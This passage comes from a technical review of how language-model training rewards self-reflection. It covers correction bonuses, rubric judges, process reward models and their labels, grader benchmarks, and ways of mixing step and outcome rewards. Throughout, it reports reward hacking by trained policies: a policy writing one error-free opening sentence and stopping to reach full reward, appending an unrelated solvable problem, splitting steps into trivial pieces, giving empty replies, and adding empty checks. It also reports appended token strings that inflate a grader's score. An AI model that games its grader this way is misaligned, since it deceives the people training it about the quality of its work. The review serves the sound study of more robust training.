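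Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, analyse the same problem for models that answer a question about a video, look at the video again and then confirm or change the answer. Let *a* be the chance that the first answer is right, ρ the chance that reflection repairs a wrong answer, and δ the chance that it spoils a right one. The final answer is right if the first was right and survived, or was wrong and got repaired:

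chance of a right final answer = a(1 − δ) + (1 − a)ρ = ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a

improvement from reflection = ρ − (ρ + δ)a

Suppose reflection corrects 30% of wrong first answers (ρ = 0.3) and spoils 5% of right ones (δ = 0.05). If first-answer accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, final accuracy rises only from 69% to 75.5%, because reflection would have corrected some of the mistakes anyway. The improvement from reflection falls from 9 points to 5.5. Rewarding only that improvement would therefore penalise the model for better first answers.

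Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for the final answer plus a bonus for each correction. On one video benchmark, first-answer accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.3%, while final accuracy rose from 60.1% to 60.8%. When they rewarded the first answer and the reflection separately, each on its own tokens, first-answer accuracy was 61.0% and final accuracy was 61.6%. These differences are small and come from single training runs. They fit the idea that a correction bonus weakens the incentive to get the first answer right, but they don't show that the model learned to make mistakes on purpose. The study also had no run without the bonus, so its effect can't be separated from that of rewarding only the final answer.

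Other systems have different ways of paying for a correction. He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, trained TIRESRAG-R1, a model that searches documents to answer questions and may revise its answer once. A correction earns +1, spoiling a right answer costs 1, and anything else earns 0. They multiply this by 0.3 and add it to the reward for the last answer. Wan, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, trained models on problems with images. They give 0.5 for a correct first solution, and then 0.5 for a reflection that corrects a wrong answer, 0.25 for one that keeps a right answer, and −0.25 for one that spoils it. Leaving out the rewards for format, length and other qualities, the totals are:

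| First answer → last answer | He and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Wrong → right | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Right → wrong | −0.3 | 0.25 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |

In TIRESRAG-R1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than two right answers, although the bonus fades towards the end of training. Wan and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the first solution separately. But they give 0.25 for keeping a right answer, whatever the reflection says, and another 0.25 for putting the reflection in the correct tags, so a reflection that only says "yes, that's right" earns both. A separate reward for responses near a target length discourages padding, but doesn't require the model to check anything.

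*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) avoids the problem by asking for a reflection only after a failed attempt. If the next attempt succeeds, training reinforces only the tokens of the reflection, so it never reinforces the original mistake. But the model gets no practice at checking an answer that might be right, which it has to do when nobody tells it whether it has failed.

*M3-AD* (2026), a system for spotting defects in manufactured goods, compares the model's verdict before and after reflection and rewards a real improvement. But about 30% of the easy examples in its fine-tuning data contain a reflection meant to spell out the evidence for a verdict that was already correct.

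### Several reflections, one score

Long responses often contain many reflections, but the RLERR judge returns one score for all of them, and its instructions don't specify how to weigh a good reflection against a bad one. Suppose a model approves the faulty expansion, notices the error two lines later and fixes it. The response scores at most 2 if the cap applies to any failure of truthfulness, but 6–8 if the judge goes by the final result.

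Each way of combining reflections encourages a different amount of checking. Under a strict cap, every extra check adds risk, so the model would do better to check less. If 5% of its verdicts are wrong and the errors are independent, a response with ten checks has a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong verdict. If the best reflection sets the score, the model can add any number of empty checks without lowering its score, as long as one check is good. An average would discourage empty checks, but also routine checks that are worth doing.

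A single score, like an outcome reward, treats the good and bad steps in a response alike. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge assess each step in 1,000 maths solutions from Qwen3-8B. The judge marked 18.2% of the steps as wrong in solutions with a right answer, and 49.9% as correct in solutions with a wrong answer.

Xie and colleagues also argue that rubric scores reward visible effort, so models learn to recheck endlessly. After training with one rubric score per response, Qwen3-8B averaged 25.4 self-correction phrases per response on the 2025 AIME, up from 0.9 before training. With scores for individual steps, it averaged 14.8. Loops trapped 48.1% of responses with the single score and 26.5% with step scores.

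However, the untrained model's share was 56.8%. The definition of a loop also covers repeated headings and duplicated paragraphs, so the untrained model could loop while writing hardly any self-corrections. Training with a single rubric score increased visible self-correction but not looping overall. The comparison lacks a model trained on outcome rewards alone, which might have learned to write many of the same phrases.

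### Criteria written for one problem

RLERR applies the same principles to every problem. Xie and colleagues instead had GPT-5 solve each problem several times and compare the correct solutions with the flawed ones to write a rubric for that problem. A rubric has three kinds of scored item. SUGGEST items reward necessary steps, PITFALL items penalise known mistakes, and BONUS items reward useful extras such as an elegant method or a cross-check. One of their examples gives x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4, and asks for xy + 1/(xy). Its rubric includes:

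- **SUGGEST:** multiply the two equations to get 12, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and conclude that the answer is 10 (three separate items).
- **PITFALL:** expand the product wrongly, especially by leaving out the 2.
- **BONUS:** find the answer without solving for x or y.

The judge decides whether each item applies and which step it belongs to. Each kind of item has a fixed budget, shared equally among its items, so a longer rubric doesn't bring a larger reward.

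A rubric for the equation in the earlier example could list "multiplies only the x by 3" as a pitfall. A model that made this mistake and fixed it might still lose points for it, while a model that expanded the bracket correctly would lose none. Being right the first time would then earn at least as much reward as making a correction. However, a strong model has to write a rubric for every training problem, and its rubrics may omit valid approaches it didn't try. These rubrics also mostly assess the mathematics itself, so a model can earn nearly all of the reward without checking its work.

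He and colleagues use general criteria, as RLERR does, but apply them to the whole of the model's reasoning. A small judge model gives a score between 0 and 1 for logical soundness, correct use of the retrieved documents, "error awareness", and clarity. The judge's instructions define error awareness as avoiding unsupported assumptions, so a model can satisfy it without reviewing its earlier steps. Removing the judge's reward lowered accuracy less than removing any of the other rewards. He and colleagues think the remaining rewards already provide part of the same guidance.

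Some direct evidence suggests that reflections should be specific to the problem. *SRPO* (2026) describes a text-only method, also called SRPO, in which a model writes reflections to guide a further attempt. The researchers swapped reflections between problems, so that a geometry problem might get advice about modular arithmetic, and the benefit on the 2024 AIME disappeared. According to GPT-4, 78–91% of the original reflections contained information relevant to the problem, such as its numbers, its constraints or a diagnosis of the mistake, compared with 8–15% of the swapped ones. This shows that the content of a reflection matters as well as its format. It doesn't show that precise criticism works better than vague criticism on the same problem, because the swapped reflections were about different problems.

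Some criteria require only that certain words or topics appear in the reasoning. *REA-RL* (2025) penalises responses that contain too few words like "wait", "check" and "but". The penalty is meant only to stop a separate reward for brevity from eliminating reflection, and it applies only to responses whose density of these words falls in the lowest fifth of those observed. But an empty double-check avoids the penalty as well as a real one. *SciGen-Verifier* (2026), which trains a model to assess scientific images, rewards reasoning for the share of a rubric's checkpoints it explicitly mentions, such as whether a curve passes through the origin. The model can earn this reward by raising the question, even if it gives the wrong answer, so a separate reward has to cover the final judgement.

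*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when a rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges using it preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's gains were mostly on criteria that check whether something is present, such as completeness. A stronger judge didn't solve the problem because it applied the same incomplete rubric.

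Truthfulness leaves the least room for this because it depends on whether a claim is correct, which a program can test in some domains. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) trains models to write their reasoning in a structured form, then extracts individual claims and compares them with known facts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program for the criteria that code can check and a judge for the rest. In the algebra example, a program could confirm that 3 × 2 = 6 and that 11 satisfies the original equation. A judge would still have to decide whether the substitution was worth doing or merely repeated a check the model had already made.

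## How reliable are the graders of reasoning steps, and how do models exploit them?

Every rule for rewarding reflections needs a grader that can tell right steps from wrong ones. In the equation example, a grader that misses the faulty expansion in step 1 will favour the reflection that approves it over the one that fixes it, so training will reinforce the wrong reflection. Consistent mistakes are the most dangerous, as with weak tests for code, because the policy can learn to exploit them for reward without reasoning well.

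### Kinds of grader and where their labels come from

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts PRMs by how they produce a score. A *discriminative* PRM outputs a number for each step, usually between 0 and 1. A *generative* PRM writes a critique of the step before giving a verdict. An *implicit* PRM learns without labels for individual steps, using weaker signals such as whether the final answer was right. An LLM judge like the one in RLERR needs only instructions, although some teams train their judges too.

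Discriminative and generative PRMs learn from solutions with a label on each step. Human labels are the most trustworthy but are expensive. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) notes that PRM800K, the best-known human-labelled set, took 800,000 step labels to cover 12,000 problems. Other teams therefore label steps automatically, for example with formal proof tools, or ask people to label only the steps that an automatic method labels with low confidence.

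A widely used automatic method is *Monte Carlo estimation*. It cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and counts how many of these continuations reach the right answer:

label = continuations with the right answer / all continuations

A simpler version labels the step correct if at least one continuation succeeds. Both versions need only the final answers, which RLVR already has.

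### How continuation labels reward a mistake

Suppose a model has written the faulty step 3x − 2 = 2x + 5, and we sample eight continuations. Six carry the mistake through to x = 7. In the other two, the model notices the mistake, corrects it and reaches x = 11. The step gets a label of 0.25, or "correct" under the simpler version, although it is still wrong.

If the model recovers from a wrong step in 20% of continuations, at least one of eight will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), and the step will be labeled "right". On hard problems, a right step can be labeled "wrong". If the model finishes the problem in only 10% of continuations, all eight will fail 43% of the time.

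Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared continuation labels with the human labels in PRM800K. When they used seven Qwen models to write the continuations, the labels agreed with the human ones on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Using more capable models or more continuations didn't solve the problem. We would expect this if better models also repair more of the mistakes they start from.

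To correct the labels, Xie and colleagues used a small Qwen model to check each successful continuation for a later step that explicitly corrected the one being labelled. If there was one, they counted the continuation as a failure for the labelled step. Agreement with human labels rose to between 66.7% and 69.3%, and a larger judge model raised the best result to 71.0%. They then trained a process reward model (PRM) on the corrected labels, replaced any label that differed sharply from the PRM's score, and trained again, repeating this three times.

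In one of their examples, the task is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly factors 10,101 as 3 × 7 × 481 but then treats 481 as prime, which gives 484. Since 481 = 13 × 37, the correct answer is 3 + 37 = 40. A PRM trained on plain continuation labels gave the mistaken step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 after the label correction and to 35.8 after the repeated training.

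A continuation label is a reasonable estimate of how likely the model is to succeed from a given step, and some researchers deliberately define PRMs that way. But it is a poor basis for rewarding self-checks. In the example about the divisors of 36, both the bare assertion ("Yes, 36 has 9 divisors") and the full list of divisors come after a right answer. Nearly every continuation from either one will succeed, so both get a label close to 1.

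Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid sampling continuations. They measure how far a step moves the model's own probabilities towards the right answer and away from wrong ones:

label = change in log probability of the right answer − average change in log probability of wrong answers

If a step in the equation example doubles the probability of 11 from 0.2 to 0.4 and halves that of 7 from 0.3 to 0.15, the score is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39. The method then rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1. Producing the labels took 84% less time than sampling continuations, and PRMs trained on them were better at assessing steps.

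However, a step that just states the right answer should also score well, because it makes that answer more probable. Even a rigorous check would score close to zero if it confirmed something the model already treated as highly probable. Neither kind of automatic label therefore distinguishes a real confirmation from an empty one.

### Comparing graders on ProcessBench

ProcessBench, a common test of step graders, contains 3,400 solutions by 12 models to problems from four sets, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH). Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the whole solution as correct, and the grader has to do the same. The grader's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a grader that approves everything scores zero.

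The scores below come from Rahman and colleagues and Xie and colleagues.

| Grader | Source of step labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-MC | Continuations | 48.7 | 19.9 | 30.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Continuations | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Humans | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-NAIT | Continuations, corrected as described above | 77.9 | 42.8 | 57.4 |
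| GPT-4o | None (prompted judge) | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| ScalePRM (14B) | Majority vote of 16 LLM verifications | 72.0 | 65.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations, filtered with a strong LLM | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

Plain continuation labels produce the weakest graders. The first and fourth rows come from the same experiment and start from the same solutions, so their difference of 27 points is good evidence that label errors cause much of the weakness. The human-labelled PRM doesn't score highest, but the graders differ in size and amount of training data, so its score is weak evidence about the quality of human labels.

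### Can a judge check work that it couldn't do?

Wang and colleagues name GPT-4o as an example of a judge for RLERR. GPT-4o would have to judge reasoning steps without seeing the right answer, and it is much worse at competition mathematics than the models it would grade. Rahman and colleagues list its accuracy on the 2024 AIME as 9.3%, while the two models that RLERR trains scored 40.2% and 55.6% on the same exam before that training.

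Whether checking a solution is easier than finding it depends on the problem. Someone who can't solve equations can still check that x = 11 satisfies 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 by doing the arithmetic. But many competition problems ask for a count or a minimum, and there is no equation to put the answer into. To check that two weighings are the minimum needed to find a counterfeit coin, a grader needs a strategy that works in two and an argument that one is not enough.

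GPT-4o's scores don't show much of an advantage for checking. It solves 43.3% of OlympiadBench problems. On the solutions that ProcessBench takes from the same source, it finds the first error in 45.8% of the flawed ones and approves 58.4% of the correct ones. On Omni-MATH, it wrongly finds an error in about a third of the correct solutions. (The comparison is rough because pinpointing the first error is harder than deciding whether a solution is right, and the two tests may use different problems.)

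Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 21 models both solve problems and check answers. Models that solved more problems tended to be more accurate checkers. The paper measures a checker's usefulness as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's accuracy.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones will accept 54 right and 12 wrong answers out of every 100. About 82% of the accepted answers are then right, 22 points more than the solver's 60%. If the checker instead accepts 80% of wrong answers, the gain falls to 3 points. A checker that accepts most wrong answers is therefore nearly useless, even if it rarely rejects right ones.

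Strong solvers were often too lenient in this way towards their own answers and those of related models. The gains were largest on mathematical and logical tasks, and when the solver and checker came from different model families. This favours GPT-4o as a judge for RLERR, because it isn't related to the Qwen-based models it would grade. But Lu and colleagues tested verdicts on final answers, which may be easier to judge than individual reflections.

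GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would be a far better judge. *Brains vs. Bytes* (early 2025) reported that leading models couldn't reliably tell genuine olympiad solutions from obviously incorrect ones. Models have improved greatly since then, but *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026) still describes grading such proofs as difficult. The grader has to find where the argument fails and decide how much that matters, and a flawed proof can look plausible. A company training its own best model also has no stronger model to use as a judge, unless a competitor has one.

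Splitting the judge's task into narrower ones can make grading more reliable. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) replaced one general judge with five specialised judges, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty step. The five judges agreed closely with human graders (F1 of 0.93), while the general judge did not. RLERR uses a single judge that gives one score.

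*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that single scores also often tie on complex solutions. When a whole GRPO group ties, the judge's scores provide no training signal. The paper attributes the ties to using only the judge's most probable score. If a judge gives 60% probability to a score of 6 and 40% to a score of 7, the probability-weighted average is 6.4, which could separate that solution from another whose most probable score is also 6.

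*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), however, argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, in a setting where an LLM checks each response against a list of weighted criteria. That is plausible for errors unrelated to anything the policy can control. If a judge misreads one response in five at random, good responses still score higher on average. It is less plausible when a particular kind of bad response always scores well, because training will reinforce those responses.

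### Reward Under Attack: changing the text

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three PRMs for errors of this kind in *Reward Under Attack*: Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the highest scorer in the ProcessBench table, and two sizes of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step as the reward for the whole response. The Qwen PRM looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

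The first test used GPT-4o to edit solutions from ProcessBench and measured how far the reward moved. Four of the eight edits changed only the style. The other four should have lowered the reward sharply, because they made the solution no longer fit the question or added an unfounded assumption.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen PRM | Average change, Skywork PRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | −0.01 | −0.02 |
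| Make wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs ignored changes of style, as they should. Their response to real damage was inconsistent. The Qwen PRM caught most mismatched numbers but hardly reacted when the question disappeared, while the Skywork PRM reacted weakly to almost everything. (The text of the paper describes Skywork as the better of the two at catching an unrelated question, but these averages point the other way.)

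Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing rather than verify reasoning. This seems too strong for the Qwen PRM, which heavily penalised wrong numbers and unfounded assumptions. Some of the inserted assumptions may also have been harmless. One edit, for example, adds "assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a calculation. A sensible grader might ignore this addition if no later step depended on it.

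Tiwari and colleagues next searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the reward of flawed solutions. The strings that worked on the small Skywork PRM were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Adding 100 of these tokens to flawed solutions from a different exam raised their average reward from 0.31 to 0.92. Rewards from the larger Skywork PRM rose by at most 0.07, and those from the Qwen PRM barely changed. Each measurement used only eight solutions. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the Qwen PRM was harder to exploit because its reward is the lowest step score, and a string that raised one step's score lowered others.

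### Reward Under Attack: training on the scores

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2024 AIME problems using GRPO, with PRM scores as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The model had learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions.

To find out how much of the gain came from style, they rephrased the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 exam, leaving the mathematics alone. The average rewards were:

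- 0.246 before training
- 0.641 after training
- 0.472 after training and rephrasing

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 43% of that gain (0.169). Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork PRM's reward by only 0.02 on average, so the trained policy had apparently found wording that this PRM favours. The remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy was so low that most of the mathematics that earned the extra reward must still have led to wrong answers.

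The Qwen PRM failed faster. Within 100 training steps the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stopped. That sentence contains no error, and because it is the only step, its score is also the lowest step score in the response.

This PRM had the best ProcessBench score in the table and had resisted the search for harmful strings, but neither test covers what went wrong in training. Every solution in ProcessBench is an attempt at the problem, so a grader can score well there without penalising responses that make no attempt. The string search only added text, so it did not test for the higher reward that the policy got by leaving text out.

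The experiment was an unusually hard test for the PRMs. The policy was small and could solve almost none of the AIME problems, so it had few good solutions to reinforce, and exploiting the grader was the easiest way to improve its score. An outcome reward would have given the opening sentence a zero, but the experiment didn't use one. The result is therefore strong evidence against training on these PRMs' scores alone, but the experiment didn't test combining a process reward with an outcome reward.

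### ScalePRM: a grader that beat the answer key

Rahman and colleagues got much better results from a PRM. To build their training data, they had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked each solution 16 times without access to the correct answer. For each solution, they took a majority vote on every step and kept one check that agreed with the majority throughout. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on the resulting examples.

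Repeated checking made the labels more accurate. The researchers labelled 788 steps themselves without looking at the automatic labels, and agreed with the majority vote on 89% of them, compared with 76% for a single check. A PRM trained on the majority-vote labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, slightly better than the 66.4 of one trained on labels from a checker that was given the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that knowing the answer biases the checker, so it approves flawed steps when the final answer is right and rejects sound steps when the final answer is wrong.

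They then used the PRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for RLVR with the true answers. These figures come from one attempt per problem, and an AIME exam has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises that score by 3.3 points. Averaged over 16 attempts per problem, accuracy across the six benchmarks was 45.2% with the PRM and 41.4% with RLVR, so the advantage is not just luck in sampling. A reward chosen by coin toss produced no improvement.

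It is surprising that training with a fallible grader could work better than training with a perfect answer key. The PRM may reject some right answers reached by bad reasoning, while RLVR would reinforce them, but Rahman and colleagues don't test this directly. The policy may also have benefited indirectly from the larger models that produced the labels or learned from them.

The reward in this experiment was only the PRM's final yes-or-no verdict on the answer, which it gave after judging each step and explaining its judgement. A version that judged the steps without explanations scored higher on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7), but training with it gave a lower average accuracy, 44.1%. The Qwen PRM likewise did well on the benchmark without being the better reward.

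### How splitting steps raises the score

The verdict was safe to use only with strict format rules. Without them, policies learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated one that they could solve. In one case, the model had to find how many minutes a walk takes. It answered 2.5 (the right answer is 204), then multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received the full reward. The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the benchmarks fell close to zero. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it, stopped this.

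Rahman and colleagues also tried to reward the steps directly. If a solution has *n* steps and the PRM marks *k* of them correct, the reward is:

reward = 0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × verdict

The verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Response D to the question about the divisors of 36 had two correct steps and then a mistake in the last one. The policy could instead spread the same correct work over eight steps, writing "36 is 2 × 18", then "18 is 2 × 9", and so on.

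| Solution | Steps marked correct | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response D | 2 of 3 | No | 0.27 |
| Response D with the correct work split up | 8 of 9 | No | 0.36 |
| Right answer, one step marked wrong | 2 of 3 | Yes | 0.87 |
| The same, with the correct work split up | 8 of 9 | Yes | 0.96 |

GRPO magnifies this gain, which is small next to the 0.6 for a right answer. Suppose four responses all have the verdict "no", and three receive a reward of 0.27 while the fourth receives 0.36. The fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it were the only one with a right answer. Whenever the verdicts in a group agree, the advantages depend only on the share of correct steps.

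The policy learned to split steps into smaller ones. In one example, the problem was to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. At training step 80, the model solved it in 19 reasoning steps. At training step 270, it took 39, using the first ten for work that had previously taken three, with steps such as "Similarly, 97 is another number in base b". Both solutions reached the right answer, 70. This way of using the PRM gave the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

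A superficial check could raise k/n just as a split step does. For example, a PRM would probably mark "Let me double-check the factorisation; yes, it is right" as correct, because the statement is true. Rahman and colleagues didn't count checks, so we don't know whether their policies added superficial ones.

Dividing the reward by the number of steps caused the opposite problem. Under a formula borrowed from earlier work, a correct step earns 1/10 in a ten-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution. Without a penalty, policies put the whole solution into a single step.

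Models that write critiques can also exploit their graders. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training one with a process reward for resembling human critiques. When the reward measured how many of the human points a critique covered, the model wrote far too many points, because extra ones were not penalised. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

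### How the labels affect the exploit

Researchers knew of this general problem before they used PRMs for reasoning. As Tiwari and colleagues recount, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that a larger reward model delays the harm from further training but doesn't prevent it. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 training method, PURE, bases the reward on roughly the lowest step score instead of the sum. Every extra step adds to a sum, so a policy can increase its reward by writing more. Using the lowest score removes that incentive but rewards writing very little. Cheng and colleagues still considered reward hacking inevitable when PRM scores are the only reward, and described policies that wrote one step or none.

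Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used PURE to compare PRMs that differed mainly in their labels. One was trained on the human labels in PRM800K. Another, called uPRM, was trained on the same solutions without those labels, using the probabilities that a language model gives to the marks "+" and "−" after each step when several solutions are considered together.

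The human-labelled PRM was easier to exploit than uPRM. With the human-labelled PRM as the only reward, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed after about 30 training steps and began giving empty or nearly empty replies, which typically scored about 0.65. With uPRM, the same model lasted for about 100 training steps, then learned to write one correct opening step and stop. Asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote that either 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3, and scored 0.99 without solving either equation.

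Two policies already specialised in mathematics finished training with uPRM without any sign of reward hacking. The smaller one scored about four points higher, averaged over three benchmarks, than it did when trained with an outcome reward. Yet uPRM is not especially good at finding errors. Its F1 on Omni-MATH is 39.8, lower than that of the PRM trained on human labels in the ProcessBench table.

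To find the cause of the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels that uPRM had produced. The policy stopped giving empty replies and instead wrote its whole solution as a single step. In their example, it correctly finds that 4 is the largest whole number n for which 1/3 + n/7 is less than 1, and checks that 5 is too large, all in one step. Since the training method was the same as for the human-labelled PRM, they conclude that which exploit a policy finds depends mainly on the labels.

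The giant step did no harm in that example, but it defeats the purpose of a PRM. With only one step to score, the grader can't reward the check of 5 separately from the algebra before it, or penalise an empty check in the middle of a good solution.

Gadetsky and colleagues also tried adding an outcome reward on 10% of the training problems, as Cheng and colleagues had recommended. This did not reliably delay the collapse. In one run with the human-labelled PRM, the policy collapsed sooner with the outcome reward than without it. Gadetsky and colleagues weighted the two rewards equally and suggest that different weights, or checking answers on more problems, might have worked better.

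## How are step rewards and final-answer rewards combined?

Gadetsky and colleagues added an outcome reward to the step reward with equal weights. Other researchers have tried different weights, used one reward to switch the other on or off, adjusted the step scores before adding them, or used the scores only to choose which responses to train on. These rules can treat the same response in opposite ways.

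Suppose the policy writes four responses to a problem, and a grader gives each one a step score between 0 and 1:

| Response | Final answer | Outcome reward | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 1 | 0.9 |
| Lucky | Right | 1 | 0.3 |
| Fluent | Wrong | 0 | 0.9 |
| Poor | Wrong | 0 | 0.2 |

The lucky response is like C in the question about the divisors of 36, where C added the digits and happened to get the correct answer, 9. The fluent response is harder to judge because the grader may have overrated it for its fluency, or it may deserve most of its score, as D would for reasoning correctly until its last step. With an outcome reward alone, GRPO gives each of the two right answers an advantage of +1 and each of the two wrong ones −1.

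### Weighted sums

The simplest rule adds the two rewards, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 on the step score:

reward = λ × step score + (1 − λ) × outcome reward

The lucky response then gets 1 − 0.7λ and the fluent one gets 0.9λ. These are equal at λ = 0.625, and above that the fluent wrong answer beats the lucky right one. GRPO turns the rewards into these advantages:

| λ | Sound | Lucky | Fluent | Poor |
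|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | +1.34 | +0.36 | −0.28 | −1.42 |
| 0.8 | +1.25 | −0.42 | +0.56 | −1.39 |
| 1 | +0.99 | −0.84 | +0.99 | −1.15 |

At λ = 0.8, training reinforces the fluent response and discourages the lucky one.

If λ is below 0.5, right answers always rank above wrong ones. But when every answer in the group is wrong, only the step scores affect the advantages, as in the example of split steps. A tiny weight on the step score therefore has the same effect as a large one on problems the model can't yet solve.

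Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested three mixtures on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, along with each reward alone. The accuracy on GSM8K, the school arithmetic set, was:

| λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 61.10% |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.73% |

More weight on the steps generally meant higher accuracy. The step reward comes from a program that compares each calculation with a reference solution, not from an LLM judge's assessment of quality. The reward is the share of calculations that match, so fluent writing isn't rewarded. The last calculation in a reference solution normally gives the answer, so even the steps-only reward depends partly on getting the answer right. Palandye and colleagues attribute the low result at λ = 0.1 to conflict between the two rewards, but each figure comes from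 a single training run, so it could be chance.

The most accurate model didn't have the best reasoning. In a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the steps-only model's solutions had no contradictions or unsupported jumps, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model and 60% for the model trained with λ = 0.9. The steps-only model wrote long solutions that sometimes repeated steps or strayed from the problem. The small weight on the answer at λ = 0.9 may have been enough to prevent this, but 45 questions are too few to be sure.

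Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also found that weighting the steps heavily worked, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic problems where a program could check every step. Of the weighted sums they tried, the one with λ = 0.8 gave the best balance of accuracy and valid reasoning.

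The results are worse when a learned model scores the steps. Ye and colleagues added the average score from a process reward model (PRM) to the outcome reward with a weight of 0.8. Compared with using the outcome reward alone, this lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average across five mathematics benchmarks from 49.9% to 47.3%, and a small Llama model's from 23.6% to 15.7%. The Qwen policy had learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised its average step score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that outcome rewards can outperform PRMs in reinforcement learning, even though PRMs are often better for choosing among finished solutions.

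### Fading the step reward out

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The four kinds of task were choosing shots, ordering them, setting the cut points, and finishing the sound and transitions, which they call Fine Cut. An LLM judge scored every turn, meaning one round of reasoning and tool use, and each turn received its own advantage:

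advantage of a turn = outcome advantage + λ × step advantage

The step advantage compares a turn's score with the scores for the same turn number in the other attempts. One model trained with λ fixed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. For another, λ stayed at 0.5 until update 20, then faded to zero by update 30. The results on 81 tasks from films outside the training set were:

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Attempts that ran out of budget | Turns with self-correction wording |
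|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 17.7% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 19.0% |
| Fixed step weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 24.8% |
| Fading step weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 36.0% |

With λ = 0.5, this formula gives the four whole responses advantages of +1.50, +0.58, −0.50 and −1.57. This is the order a trainer would want, so the ranking doesn't show what went wrong. The problem probably came from scoring each turn separately. Inspecting more footage and reasoning for longer can look sensible at any given turn, but the model did so much of both that it often stopped before delivering an edit.

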